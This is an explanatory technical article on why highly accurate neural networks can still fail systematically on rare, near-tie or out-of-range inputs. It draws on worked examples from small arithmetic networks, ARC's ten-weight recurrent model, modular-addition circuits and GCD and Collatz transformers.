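# Approximate and exact learned algorithms: why highly accurate networks fail on rare and extreme inputs

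## When is a learned algorithm exact, and when only approximate?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure usually sets the weights from examples. Engineers mostly use networks for tasks such as recognising faces, where no one can write down the correct rule. Researchers also train them on algorithmic tasks, in which a known rule fixes the correct output for every valid input. Examples include addition and parity, which means determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The known rule is called the target function, and training aims to produce a network that computes it.

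A learned algorithm is exact if it gives the correct output on every input in a stated domain, and approximate if it is right on most inputs but wrong on some valid ones. What counts as "most" depends on the input distribution, which is how likely each input is to be drawn for training or testing. Both kinds of algorithm can have a high accuracy score, and the score doesn't identify which inputs fail.

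Consider two imaginary networks that add pairs of five-digit numbers and get about 99.9% of random sums right. The scattered adder makes mistakes with no pattern. The short-carry adder fails exactly when a carry passes through three or more consecutive digit positions (a carry cascade). In 45,678 + 54,322, the units make 10, and the carry then passes through four positions where the digits sum to 9, giving 100,000. Two random digits sum to 10 or more with probability 0.45 and to exactly 9 with probability 0.1. In a five-digit sum, a carry can start in two positions that have at least three more ahead of them. The chance of a carry cascade is 2 × 0.45 × 0.1³ = 0.0009, so the short-carry adder gets 99.91% of random sums right.

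On pairs of numbers that total exactly 100,000, the scattered adder still gets about 99.9% right, but the short-carry adder gets 99% wrong, because every such pair sets off a long carry unless both numbers end in two zeros. The short-carry adder computes a definite rule that differs from addition, and it is exact on the narrower domain of sums whose carries pass through at most two positions. The scattered adder is not exact on any domain that can be described without listing its errors. Real networks can resemble the short-carry adder. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) describes one that is 99% accurate but fails on carry cascades.

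### What a network computes, and how training shapes it

For the tasks discussed here, a network scores each candidate answer for an input and outputs the one with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of a wrong one. The network's answer is right whenever the margin is positive, however small.

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a short list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models from the Alignment Research Center, includes a recurrent network with only ten weights. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and should pick out the position of the smaller. The hidden state h holds two numbers, starts at zero and changes at each step by the rule

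hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(U hₜ + v xₜ)

where U and v are arrays of weights and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A last array of weights turns the final hidden state into two scores. ARC gives a hand-set choice of the ten weights that does this job perfectly. After the first step the hidden state holds x₀ and −x₀, with zero in place of the negative one. After the second it holds x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, again with zero in place of the negative one. The scores come out as x₁ − x₀ for the first position and x₀ − x₁ for the second, so the higher score always belongs to the smaller number. This is an exact algorithm in ten numbers.

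Large language models use another design, the transformer, which Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe in detail. A transformer works on tokens, which are characters or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that also encodes the token's position, and passes all the vectors through a fixed number of layers. Each layer contains an operation called attention, which moves information between positions. For a given position, attention computes a score s for every position it may draw on, then converts the scores into shares with the softmax function:

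share of position j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The shares are positive and sum to 1. The given position receives an average of vectors computed at the other positions, weighted by these shares, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. A recurrent network takes more steps on longer inputs, while a transformer has the same number of layers regardless of input length, unless it writes out intermediate tokens before its answer.

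A circuit is the part of a network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes along the way) that carries out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it more formally as a portion of the graph of all the network's computations. The graph's nodes are components such as attention layers, and its edges are the flows of information between them. A circuit for carrying the one in addition, for example, may work for short carries and fail for long ones.

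Trainers minimise a smooth measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss, rather than the number of wrong answers. Cho (2025) explains in *Machine Learning* that the number of wrong answers is a poor guide because a tiny change to the weights almost never turns a wrong answer into a right one, so the count stays flat and doesn't show which way to move the weights. To compute the cross-entropy loss, softmax converts the scores of the candidate answers into probabilities. The loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. Gradient descent computes how the average loss would respond to a small change in each weight, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

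When margins are small, the size of a change in loss is a poor guide to whether the answer has become wrong. With two candidate answers and a margin m, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.127, a margin of 0.01 gives 0.688, and a margin of −0.01 gives 0.698. Reducing the margin from 2 to 0.01 therefore raises the loss by 0.56 without changing the answer, while reducing it further to −0.01 makes the answer wrong but raises the loss by only 0.01.

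### Average error and worst-case error

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, separate two goals that a trainer might have. Let ℓ(x) be 1 if the network's answer to input x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average error under an input distribution ρ is the expected value of ℓ when x comes from ρ:

A(ρ) = Σₓ ρ(x) ℓ(x)

This is simply the probability of a wrong answer. The worst-case error ignores probabilities and takes the supremum over all valid inputs:

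W = supₓ ℓ(x)

The supremum is the least upper bound of a set of values. Here the only possible values are 0 and 1, so it is the largest value that occurs. A single counterexample, meaning a valid input that the network gets wrong, therefore makes W equal to 1. The definition in György and colleagues also allows inputs with several correct answers and other measures of error, such as the squared distance from the correct value when the output is a real number. In that case W measures how far off the worst answer is.

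An average can never exceed the largest value in it, so A(ρ) ≤ W for every distribution ρ. If the worst-case error is zero, the average error is also zero under every distribution. But if the network has a counterexample x′, the average error is 1 under a distribution that always produces x′. The worst-case error therefore equals the highest average error over all possible distributions. In György and colleagues' terms, exact learning is the same as generalising to the worst possible change of distribution.

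Low average error under a single distribution does not guarantee low worst-case error. If ρ never produces x′, the average error can be exactly zero while the worst-case error is 1. If a distribution gives every input some probability, an average error of exactly zero would rule out counterexamples, but a tester can only observe an absence of errors in a finite sample. Under the uniform distribution on five-digit sums, one wrong sum adds 10⁻¹⁰ to the average error, and a test with a million random questions has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. Adding a few more test distributions does not solve the problem, because the counterexample may be rare in all of them. György and colleagues also prove that identifying the correct rule sometimes requires an enormous random sample.

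György and colleagues argue that an algorithm should be judged by its worst case. People expect an algorithm to be general, so its developer has no distribution that represents its future use, and it is natural to require that it always be correct. This argument is strongest for a component that others will build on without knowing its weak spots. It is weaker where someone knows the inputs in advance and an occasional mistake does little harm. The 99.91% adder may work well enough there, but its accuracy falls to 1% if the inputs change to pairs that total 100,000.

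### Exact on which inputs, and in which arithmetic?

Both definitions refer to valid inputs, so "exact" has a clear meaning only once those inputs are specified. The easiest domain is a finite list. Five-digit addition has 10¹⁰ possible questions, and a tester could in principle run a small network on all of them. Ten-digit addition is also finite, but its 10²⁰ questions are too many to test exhaustively.

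Theorists often fix an input length and require correctness on every input of that length. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) gives such a guarantee for binary addition and multiplication. The method trains many networks independently, averages their outputs and rounds each averaged output to 0 or 1. With enough networks, the result is correct with high probability on all inputs of the chosen bit length at once. This is the probability that training succeeds, and when it does, the result is correct on every one of those inputs.

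Testing at short lengths cannot by itself establish that an algorithm is correct at all lengths. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to do schoolbook arithmetic on a grid, reading and writing one cell at a time. They also constructed an incorrect controller for binary addition (a controller is the part that chooses the next move). This controller is exact on sums with operands of up to three digits, where it makes the same moves as the correct one, but it stops too early on longer sums. It is only slightly more complicated, with 14 internal states compared with the correct controller's 11.

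Testing longer inputs rules out this particular rival, but Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two controllers of this kind and compute a length L such that, if they agree on all inputs up to L, they agree on every input. A proof may still succeed for a specific controller because it can use that controller's structure. The question is somewhat less clear-cut for real transformers. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that theorists treat a transformer as able to read inputs of any length, whereas a working model has a large but fixed limit.

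A computer rounds each number to fit a limited number of bits, so what a network computes depends on the number format as well as the weights. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran language models twice on the same prompts and hardware, always taking the highest-scoring token, and changed only the 16-bit number format. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of the prompts led to different outputs. The first difference usually came at a token where the top two scores were almost tied. With one of the models, changing the format changed whether the answer was correct on 19% of a set of school mathematics problems. Anyone claiming that a trained network is exact therefore has to name the number format or show that the margin between the top two scores is always large enough for rounding not to matter. If rounding can move each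 score by up to r, a margin above 2r is safe, since the two scores may move in opposite directions.

The effect of limited precision also depends on input length. In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every position a positive share of attention, however small. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) analyses attention with p bits of precision, where any term no larger than 2⁻ᵖ before normalisation becomes zero. Beyond a certain input length, only the top-scoring positions then keep any share, and attention takes a plain average over them. The same weights therefore perform different computations on short and long inputs. Rounding can also help. Papazov and colleagues prove that one type of network built on softmax can copy any controller with d internal states perfectly. Their result uses d + 1 hidden dimensions in exact arithmetic, but d are enough under suitable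 rounded arithmetic, where softmax can reach exactly 0 and 1.

### Three meanings of "extreme" input

People call an input extreme for different reasons, and a network can cope with one sort of extremity and fail on another.

An input may be rare under the training distribution, which makes it a tail input, without looking unusual. The digits of 45,678 + 54,322 are ordinary, but the sum is a tail input because every column produces a carry. In ten-digit addition, the deepest class of carry cascades that Quirke and colleagues track makes up about 3 in 10,000 random questions. Because rarity depends on the training distribution, a trainer can remove it by drawing such sums more often, as Quirke and colleagues did.

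An approximate algorithm can also fail on inputs close to a boundary between two answers. ARC's ten-weight network is perfect when its weights are set by hand, but the trained version falls just short. Near the boundary, the difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. The comparison is correct only if a₀ and a₁ are equal, and after training they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. On a plane with axes x₀ and x₁, the network's dividing line is therefore tilted slightly from the true line x₀ = x₁, and the network gets every pair in the thin wedge between the lines wrong. The wedge covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all directions, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured on normally distributed inputs. Scaling both numbers equally doesn't change the result, so if the network fails on 1 and 1.0002, it also fails on 1,000 and 1,000.2. Such pairs may be common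 in some uses, such as comparing nearly equal prices.

Finally, the input may lie outside the training range. For a network trained on sums with at most three digits, every four-digit sum is extreme in this sense, even 1,000 + 1,000, which involves no carry and no borderline case. Average error on the training distribution doesn't limit the error on such inputs, because that distribution gives them zero probability. Still, some of the networks that Papazov and colleagues trained on operands of at most three digits passed all their tests at 5,000 digits.

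An input can be both rare and exactly on the boundary. György and colleagues give the example of two rules for comparing a pair of binary numbers, "greater than" and "greater than or equal to". The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens for about 1 in 4.3 billion random pairs of 32-bit numbers. A network that computed "greater than" when the target function was "greater than or equal to" would pass almost any random test but fail whenever the two numbers were equal.

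## How do small numerical errors inside a network become wrong answers?

The ten-weight network in AlgZoo, which ARC released in January 2026, is small enough for a person to follow every computation on paper. It belongs to a family of networks that read a list of numbers and should find the position of the second largest. In a list of two, that is the position of the smaller one. The trained network carries out the right steps in the right order, and its mistakes come entirely from slightly inaccurate weights.

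### An exact setting of the ten weights

In the update rule hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(U hₜ + v xₜ), v holds two weights and U holds four. The last four, R, turn the final hidden state into scores. ARC's exact, hand-set version uses only the values 1 and −1:

- v = (1, −1)
- U has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1)
- R has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

The hidden state contains two numbers, r and s, which both start at zero. The check depends on the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which holds for every z because one of the terms is always zero.

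1. After the first input, r₁ = ReLU(x₀) and s₁ = ReLU(−x₀), so r₁ − s₁ = x₀.
2. After the second input, r₂ = ReLU(−r₁ + s₁ + x₁) = ReLU(x₁ − x₀), and s₂ = ReLU(r₁ − s₁ − x₁) = ReLU(x₀ − x₁).
3. The first position scores r₂ − s₂ = x₁ − x₀, and the second position scores s₂ − r₂ = x₀ − x₁.

With inputs 5 and 3, the hidden state is first (5, 0) and then (0, 2). The scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position, which holds the 3. The same steps work for any two different real numbers. They still work when the arithmetic is rounded, because subtraction in standard floating-point arithmetic never gives the wrong sign.

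### Where the trained weights go wrong

The trained weights look less tidy than the hand-set ones, but ARC simplifies them by rescaling. Multiplying all the weights into one hidden number by a positive constant, and dividing all the weights out of it by the same constant, leaves the scores unchanged. After this rescaling, v is again (1, −1), and U has rows (−α, β) and (γ, −δ). ARC found that α and δ lie between 0 and 1, β and γ are at least 1, and the signs in R match those in the hand-set version.

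Let D be the second position's score minus the first's. The network picks the second position when D is positive, so D should be positive exactly when x₀ is larger than x₁. The signs in R mean that D = Q s₂ − P r₂ for two positive numbers P and Q. If x₀ is positive, the hidden state after the first input is (x₀, 0), and the second step gives

r₂ = ReLU(x₁ − αx₀) and s₂ = ReLU(γx₀ − x₁)

Each ReLU is either switched on or at zero, which leaves three cases:

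| Second input | D | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ below αx₀ | Q(γx₀ − x₁) | Always |
| x₁ between αx₀ and γx₀ | (Pα + Qγ)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ | Only if the two coefficients are equal |
| x₁ above γx₀ | −P(x₁ − αx₀) | Always |

D is positive in the first case, where x₁ is the smaller number, and negative in the last, where x₁ is the larger. Approximate weights cause no errors in either case. The middle case contains the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. There, D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ = Pα + Qγ and a₁ = P + Q. Negative values of x₀ give three more cases of the same kind. The middle one has the same a₁, but its a₀ is Pβ + Qδ.

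The score difference is therefore piecewise linear, with six pieces, and the network is exact if a₀ equals a₁ in the two middle pieces. This can happen even when some weights differ from 1. For example, with P = Q, α = 0.5 and γ = 1.5, the two deviations cancel and the answer is still exact for positive x₀. In the network ARC trained, they almost cancel, which leaves the mismatch of about 1 part in 2¹¹ (2,048) in both middle pieces.

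This mismatch produces the thin wedges of wrong answers. The network's dividing line, x₁ = (a₀/a₁)x₀, has a slope of about 1 ± 2⁻¹¹, while the true line has a slope of 1. Near a slope of 1, turning a line by a small angle of θ radians changes its slope by about 2θ, so the angle between the two lines is about 2⁻¹². The wedges for positive and negative inputs together span about 2⁻¹¹ radians out of a full circle of 2π. Pairs of independent standard normal numbers are equally likely to point in any direction, so the network gets about 2⁻¹¹/(2π) of them wrong, or 1 in 13,000.

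ARC obtained this figure from the weights alone, with a handful of operations, where random testing would have needed tens of thousands of samples. (ARC has since estimated average outputs from the weights of much wider networks, though only random ones, in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.)

### Near-ties fail, and large numbers do not

Suppose a₀ is the larger coefficient, with a₀/a₁ = 1.000488. For the inputs 1 and 1.0003, D is proportional to 1.000488 − 1.0003, which is positive, so the network wrongly picks the second position. For the inputs 1 and 1.001, D is negative and the network picks the correct position.

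Large numbers cause no extra errors, because multiplying both inputs by the same positive number leaves the answer unchanged. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), a thesis on the same family of networks, attributes this to their lack of biases, which are constants added at each step. Since ReLU(λz) = λ ReLU(z) for any positive λ, scaling the inputs of a network without biases by λ multiplies every hidden number and every score by λ.

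Scaling the inputs changes how confident the network appears. For the inputs 1 and 1.0003, the two scores are almost equal, so softmax assigns each position a probability near one half. Multiplying the inputs by a million also multiplies the score difference by a million, which pushes the probability of the wrong answer close to 1. A large gap between the scores is therefore not evidence that this network is right.

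The error rate of 1 in 13,000 describes normally distributed inputs, which are rarely close together. To see what happens when they are, draw the ratio x₀/x₁ at random near 1. The correct answer changes at a ratio of exactly 1, and the network's answer changes at a₁/a₀, which is 2⁻¹¹ above or below it. Ratios between these two points give wrong answers. If x₀/x₁ − 1 is uniform between −2⁻¹¹ and 2⁻¹¹, the wrong answers fill exactly half of the interval:

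| How the inputs are drawn | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two independent standard normal numbers | 99.992% |
| Ratio uniform within 1% of 1 | 97.6% |
| Ratio uniform within 0.1% of 1 | 75.6% |
| Ratio uniform within 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.05%) of 1 | 50% |

In the last row, the network gives the same answer to every pair of positive numbers, regardless of which number is smaller, so it is no more accurate than random guessing. Normally distributed inputs fall into this narrow band about once in 6,400 pairs, and all the errors come from half of those pairs.

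### Networks for longer lists

Longer lists make the same task much harder to analyse. ARC trained a network with four hidden numbers and 32 weights to find the second largest of three inputs, and it reached 98.5% accuracy. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, and used the analysis to construct an improved version by hand that is 99.99% accurate but still not exact.

A third network reads ten inputs with 16 hidden numbers and 432 weights. Its accuracy is 95.3%, and ARC understands only parts of it. One of these parts keeps track of the largest number so far. It uses two hidden numbers, m and e, and updates them at each new input x by approximately this rule:

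new m = ReLU(m + e)

new e = ReLU(x − m − e)

The first hidden number, m, stores the previous maximum. The second, e, stores the amount by which the latest input exceeds m, or zero if it doesn't. Their sum, m + e, is the largest positive input so far. For the inputs 3, 5 and 2, the pair (m, e) becomes (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0).

Other hidden numbers give the largest input when one particular position is left out. These values identify the second largest number, because the maximum changes only when the largest input is left out, and it then drops to the second largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these values. It is 99% accurate but needs 22 hidden numbers instead of 16.

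The trained network's weights only approximate this rule, and the errors can build up over ten steps. If the weights that copy the maximum forward were 0.999 instead of 1, a value of 1 stored at the first step would shrink to about 0.991 by the tenth, and a later input of 0.995 would then wrongly count as a new maximum. ARC has not worked out how the real approximation errors add up, but reports that they matter more in the more complicated parts of the network. Most of the other 11 hidden numbers have dense connections that ARC has not matched to any part of its hand-built design.

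Checking the linear pieces one at a time worked for the ten-weight network but is impractical for the 432-weight network. Wu proves that a network of this kind with n inputs and d hidden numbers has at most 2ⁿᵈ linear pieces. This limit is 16 for the ten-weight network, which has only six pieces, 4,096 for the 32-weight network, and 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, for the 432-weight network.

### How much error an answer can tolerate

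None of this means that every approximation inside a network leads to wrong answers somewhere. The rule for rounding, that a margin above twice the largest error is safe, holds for every source of error. Suppose an ideal algorithm gives each candidate answer c the score S(c), and the network's score is S(c) + e(c), where e(c) is the error from imprecise weights, rounding or anything else. Let g be the ideal gap, meaning the ideal score of the correct answer c* minus that of the runner-up. The correct answer's lead over any wrong answer c in the network is then

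S(c*) − S(c) + e(c*) − e(c) ≥ g − |e(c*)| − |e(c)|

An algorithm that picks the highest score can get every score slightly wrong and still give the right answer, as long as each error is smaller than half the gap between the two highest exact scores. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a version of this for image classifiers. Altering an image can change the predicted label only if the sizes of the changes in two of the scores add up to at least the original gap. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works.

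Errors larger than half the gap don't always change the answer. An error that raises every score equally has no effect, because only the differences between scores matter. The top answer changes exactly when errors raise some competitor's score, relative to the top answer's, by more than the original gap between them, a condition Du and colleagues state for language models. They estimate that rounding typically moved each score by about 0.026 in their setting, which explains why their outputs diverged at near-ties.

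Small numerical errors are much more likely to change a text classifier's prediction when its top two classes are close in probability. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) compared a classifier's predictions on the same text under different serving conditions in a 16-bit number format. When the top two classes were less than 0.01 apart, 30.6% of predictions changed, compared with only 0.18% when the gap was 0.25 or more. Predictions also changed more often when there were more classes, because the probability is then spread across more of them and the top two are usually closer. On a five-class task, between 6.2% and 7.8% of predictions changed, even though the scores moved only about half as far as on a two-class task.

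For the ten-weight network, the middle pieces of the score difference can be rewritten as

D = a₁(x₀ − x₁) + (a₀ − a₁)x₀

The first term is what an exact network would compute, and the second is the error. Since a₀ and a₁ differ by about 1 part in 2,048, the answer is certain to be right when the inputs differ by more than about x₀/2,048. Two different whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 differ by at least 1, and the error can offset a difference of at most about 0.49. The trained network is therefore exact on this domain, even though the same weights fail on real numbers. At 5,000 the error can offset a difference of about 2.4, so the network gets 5,000 and 5,001 wrong in one of the two orders.

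### Modular addition with approximate cosines

Researchers have studied this kind of tolerance most closely in modular addition, where the network must give the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. If p = 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered small transformers that had learned this task for p = 113. They trained the transformers on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible questions.

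The network treats addition as rotation around a circle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it places the input a at the angle 2πka/p, so that adding p brings it back to the same point. The computation has three steps:

1. The first weights turn a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers multiply and combine these to obtain the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
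3. The last weights compare the result with the angle for each candidate c and add up the frequencies:

score(c) = Σₖ Aₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here Aₖ is the strength of frequency k. When c is the correct remainder, every cosine equals 1 and the score is at its maximum.

The network that Nanda and colleagues examined in most detail uses waves at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any one of them from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) still treats such interventions as strong evidence that networks rely on these waves, and studies the separate question of why training finds them.

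The internal arithmetic is quite rough. In an exact version of step 2, the two products in the cosine identity would have equal weight, but for frequency 35, Nanda and colleagues measured weights of 40.7 and 43.6. This 7% mismatch is more than a hundred times the mismatch between a₀ and a₁ in ARC's network. The five cosines explain 95% of the variation in the final scores. The remaining 5% is mostly unhelpful, because replacing the scores with the fitted cosines lowered the loss on unseen questions from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

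Yet the low loss proves that the network's answers are all correct. When the network gets a question wrong, it gives the correct answer a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that question is at least log 2, or 0.69. One wrong answer among the roughly 8,900 questions outside the training set would make their average loss at least 0.00008, which is over 300 times the measured value. The network must therefore be right on all of them, and it had already reached 100% on the training questions. Even if the entire loss came from a single question, the margin on that question would be about 6. This argument works because the domain is small. With 10²⁰ questions, one wrong answer would have a negligible effect on the average loss.

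### Why several frequencies widen the gap

One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic. With k = 1 and a strength of 1, the correct answer scores 1, and the runner-up is one step away on the circle. The gap is

1 − cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.0015

Every score would have to be accurate to within about 0.0008. Choosing another frequency doesn't help. Because 113 is prime, any frequency from 1 to 112 only rearranges the candidates around the same 113 points, so a different wrong answer becomes the runner-up. Making the wave stronger doesn't help either if the errors grow in proportion.

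Combining frequencies does help, because each one has different near-misses. For frequency 14, the answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.99, so adding the two waves removes it from contention. The answer that is off by 16 scores above 0.96 on both waves, but frequency 52 gives it −0.65. Adding the network's five frequencies one at a time, all with a strength of 1, gives these gaps:

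| Frequencies | Highest score | Gap to the runner-up | Error each score can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0008 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 14, 35, 41, 52 | 4 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.41 | 1.20 |

With five times as many waves, the gap is about 1,600 times as large. If the network used all 56 distinct frequencies, the correct answer would score 56 and every wrong answer exactly −0.5.

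Far fewer are enough. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, estimate how many frequencies a network needs if it picks them at random. With m frequencies of equal strength, the gap exceeds δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For an even chance (ρ = 1/2) of a gap above 0.156m, this simplifies to m > ln p. For p = 113 the logarithm is 4.7, so five frequencies are enough, the number used in the network above. The derivation approximates each cosine by a parabola near its peak, so the formula is only a guide. But when McCracken and colleagues trained networks with many different values of p, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of p. Networks with a single frequency were rare and appeared only at the edge of the training settings they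 tried.

Some networks, described by McCracken and colleagues, carry out step 2 by averaging the points for a and b instead of adding their angles. This adds a weakness, because the average of two points on opposite sides of a circle lies near the centre, where a small error can greatly change its direction. At frequency 1, two numbers that are 56 apart have an average only 0.014 from the centre of a circle of radius 1. Other frequencies again compensate for this. At frequency 14, the same two numbers are only 22 degrees apart, and their average is 0.98 from the centre.

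The same scoring method appears in modular multiplication. Every non-zero remainder modulo a prime is a power of one suitable number, so multiplying two remainders means adding their exponents. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that learned to place these exponents on circles and score candidate answers by a sum of cosines. Its four frequencies were enough to keep the score of every wrong answer well below that of the correct one.

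The waves can also be square waves, which jump between two values, instead of cosines. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) analyses idealised networks for modular addition, some of which use square waves, and proves that their accuracy almost surely becomes perfect as the number of hidden units grows without limit. The paper compares the correct answer's expected lead with the variance around it.

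### When no amount of precision is enough

Modular addition tolerates rough arithmetic because p is fixed. There are finitely many questions, and with exact arithmetic the right answer to each scores higher than every wrong one by some positive gap. A network therefore answers every question correctly if the errors in its scores all stay below half the smallest gap. Larger values of p require more precision because the gap shrinks. With one frequency it is about 2π²/p², so making p ten times larger makes it a hundred times smaller. The gap also becomes small for any fixed number of frequencies once p is large enough, because some wrong answer will then lie close to the peak of every wave at once.

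Two real numbers can be arbitrarily close, so any mismatch between the coefficients a₀ and a₁ makes the network compare some pairs incorrectly. Further training that reduced the mismatch from 1 part in 2,048 to 1 part in a million would cut the error rate on normal inputs to about 1 in 6 million, but it would narrow the wedge of wrong answers, not remove it. The wedge disappears only when the coefficients are exactly equal, as in ARC's hand-set network.

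## How can a test score hide systematic failures?

The wedge of wrong answers hardly affects the ten-weight network's score, and the same can happen with any group of inputs that a test rarely includes. To see how much such a group affects a score, divide the valid inputs into classes that don't overlap, such as sums grouped by their longest carry. Let P(c) be the probability that the test distribution produces an input from class c, and let a(c) be the network's accuracy within that class. Then

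accuracy = Σ_c P(c) a(c)

Failing on every input in a class c therefore lowers a network's accuracy by exactly P(c). If P(c) is 0.001, a network that is right on all other inputs scores 99.9%, about the same as the scattered adder. In a test of 10,000 questions, each network makes about ten mistakes, give or take three by chance. A tester can tell the two apart only by sorting the mistakes into classes.

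A new input distribution changes the weights P(c), which is why the short-carry adder does badly on pairs that total 100,000. The values a(c) stay the same as long as the inputs within each class keep their relative probabilities.

### Common answers inflate a score

When some classes are much more common than others, a network can score well by handling only the common ones. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. For random pairs, this divisor is k with probability 6/(π²k²). It is 1 for about 61% of pairs, so a program that always answers 1 scores about 61%. The divisor is 2 for about 15% of pairs and 100 for only 0.006%.

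Charton gave each network two tests. One used random pairs of numbers up to a million. The other contained about 1,000 pairs for each divisor from 1 to 100, and Charton counted how many of the 100 divisors the network got right. The results depended on the number base in which the network read its inputs:

| Number base | Accuracy on random pairs | Divisors right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 997 | 61.3% | 1 |
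| 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 420 | 96.8% | 38 |

The base matters because a number's last digits show whether the factors of the base divide it. In base 10, a number that ends in 0 or 5 is a multiple of 5, but the last digits don't show whether a number is a multiple of 3 or 7. The base-10 network outputs the largest common divisor it has learned to recognise, so it almost always outputs 5 when the correct answer is 15, and 1 when the correct answer is 7.

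The sum over classes predicts these scores quite well. The base-2 network recognises only powers of 2, so its accuracy should be

(6/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = (6/π²)(4/3) ≈ 81.1%

which is close to the 81.6% that Charton measured.

Networks that saw more small numbers in training did much better. The best one, using base 2401, scored 99.1% and got 73 divisors right. It still answered 1 whenever the greatest common divisor was a prime from 29 to 97. Together, the 27 divisors it missed account for only about 0.5% of random pairs.

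A network can also learn more of the task but score lower. When Charton made large divisors more common in training as well, the base-10 network got 65 divisors right instead of 48, but its accuracy on random pairs fell from 97.6% to 94.3%. The base-2 network got 17 divisors right and scored 16.5%, because it had seen too few examples to learn the answer 1.

### Errors that follow the steps of a calculation

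The greatest-common-divisor task has few common answers, but *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) reports similar behaviour in a task with millions of different answers. This task uses the Collatz sequence, which replaces an even number n with n/2 and an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2. Starting from an odd number, the sequence rises for k steps and then halves k′ times until it reaches an odd number again. The network must output that odd number directly. From 7, the sequence runs 11, 17, 26, 13, so k is 3, k′ is 1 and the answer is 13. A random odd number has a particular pair (k, k′) with probability 2^−(k+k′).

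Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random examples each. Many of the final accuracies clustered around a few levels, such as 55%, 71% and 81%, and each level is a sum of class probabilities. The base-3 network can handle only k = k′ = 1, a quarter of all inputs, and scores 25%. The base-11 network can also handle k = 2 with k′ = 1, another eighth of all inputs, and scores about 37%. When they sorted the inputs finely enough by their last binary digits, every class was either more than 95% correct or less than 1% correct.

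The best networks scored 99.7%, but they also failed on entire classes of input. The base-24 network made 243 errors on 100,000 test questions and never answered correctly when k was 11 or more. Such inputs have probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, so failing on all of them lowered its score by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

In most wrong answers, the network does the right calculation but with the wrong number of steps. In base 27, for example, about three quarters of the wrong answers are the correct answer multiplied by exactly 2, 4 or another small power of 2, because the network halves too few times.

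Networks trained separately also fail on the same inputs. The base-15 and base-17 networks each got about 18% of the same 100,000 test questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 3,200 questions, but both were wrong on 16,955. Comparing the two networks' answers would therefore miss most of their mistakes.

Charton and Narayanan then trained new networks on data with k spread evenly from 1 to 16, and tested them on ordinary random inputs. The base-24 network improved from 99.7% to 100%, rounded to the nearest tenth of a point, but every odd-base network fell to about 1% or less. Even the 100% score doesn't show how well the base-24 network handles inputs with k of 17 or more. The new training data contained none of these inputs. Only one random odd number in 65,536 has k that large, so a test of 100,000 questions includes one or two.

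### What an errorless test proves

Suppose a network answers n independent random questions without a mistake. If its true error rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A tester can then be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n. After 10,000 correct answers, the network may still get 3 questions in 10,000 wrong.

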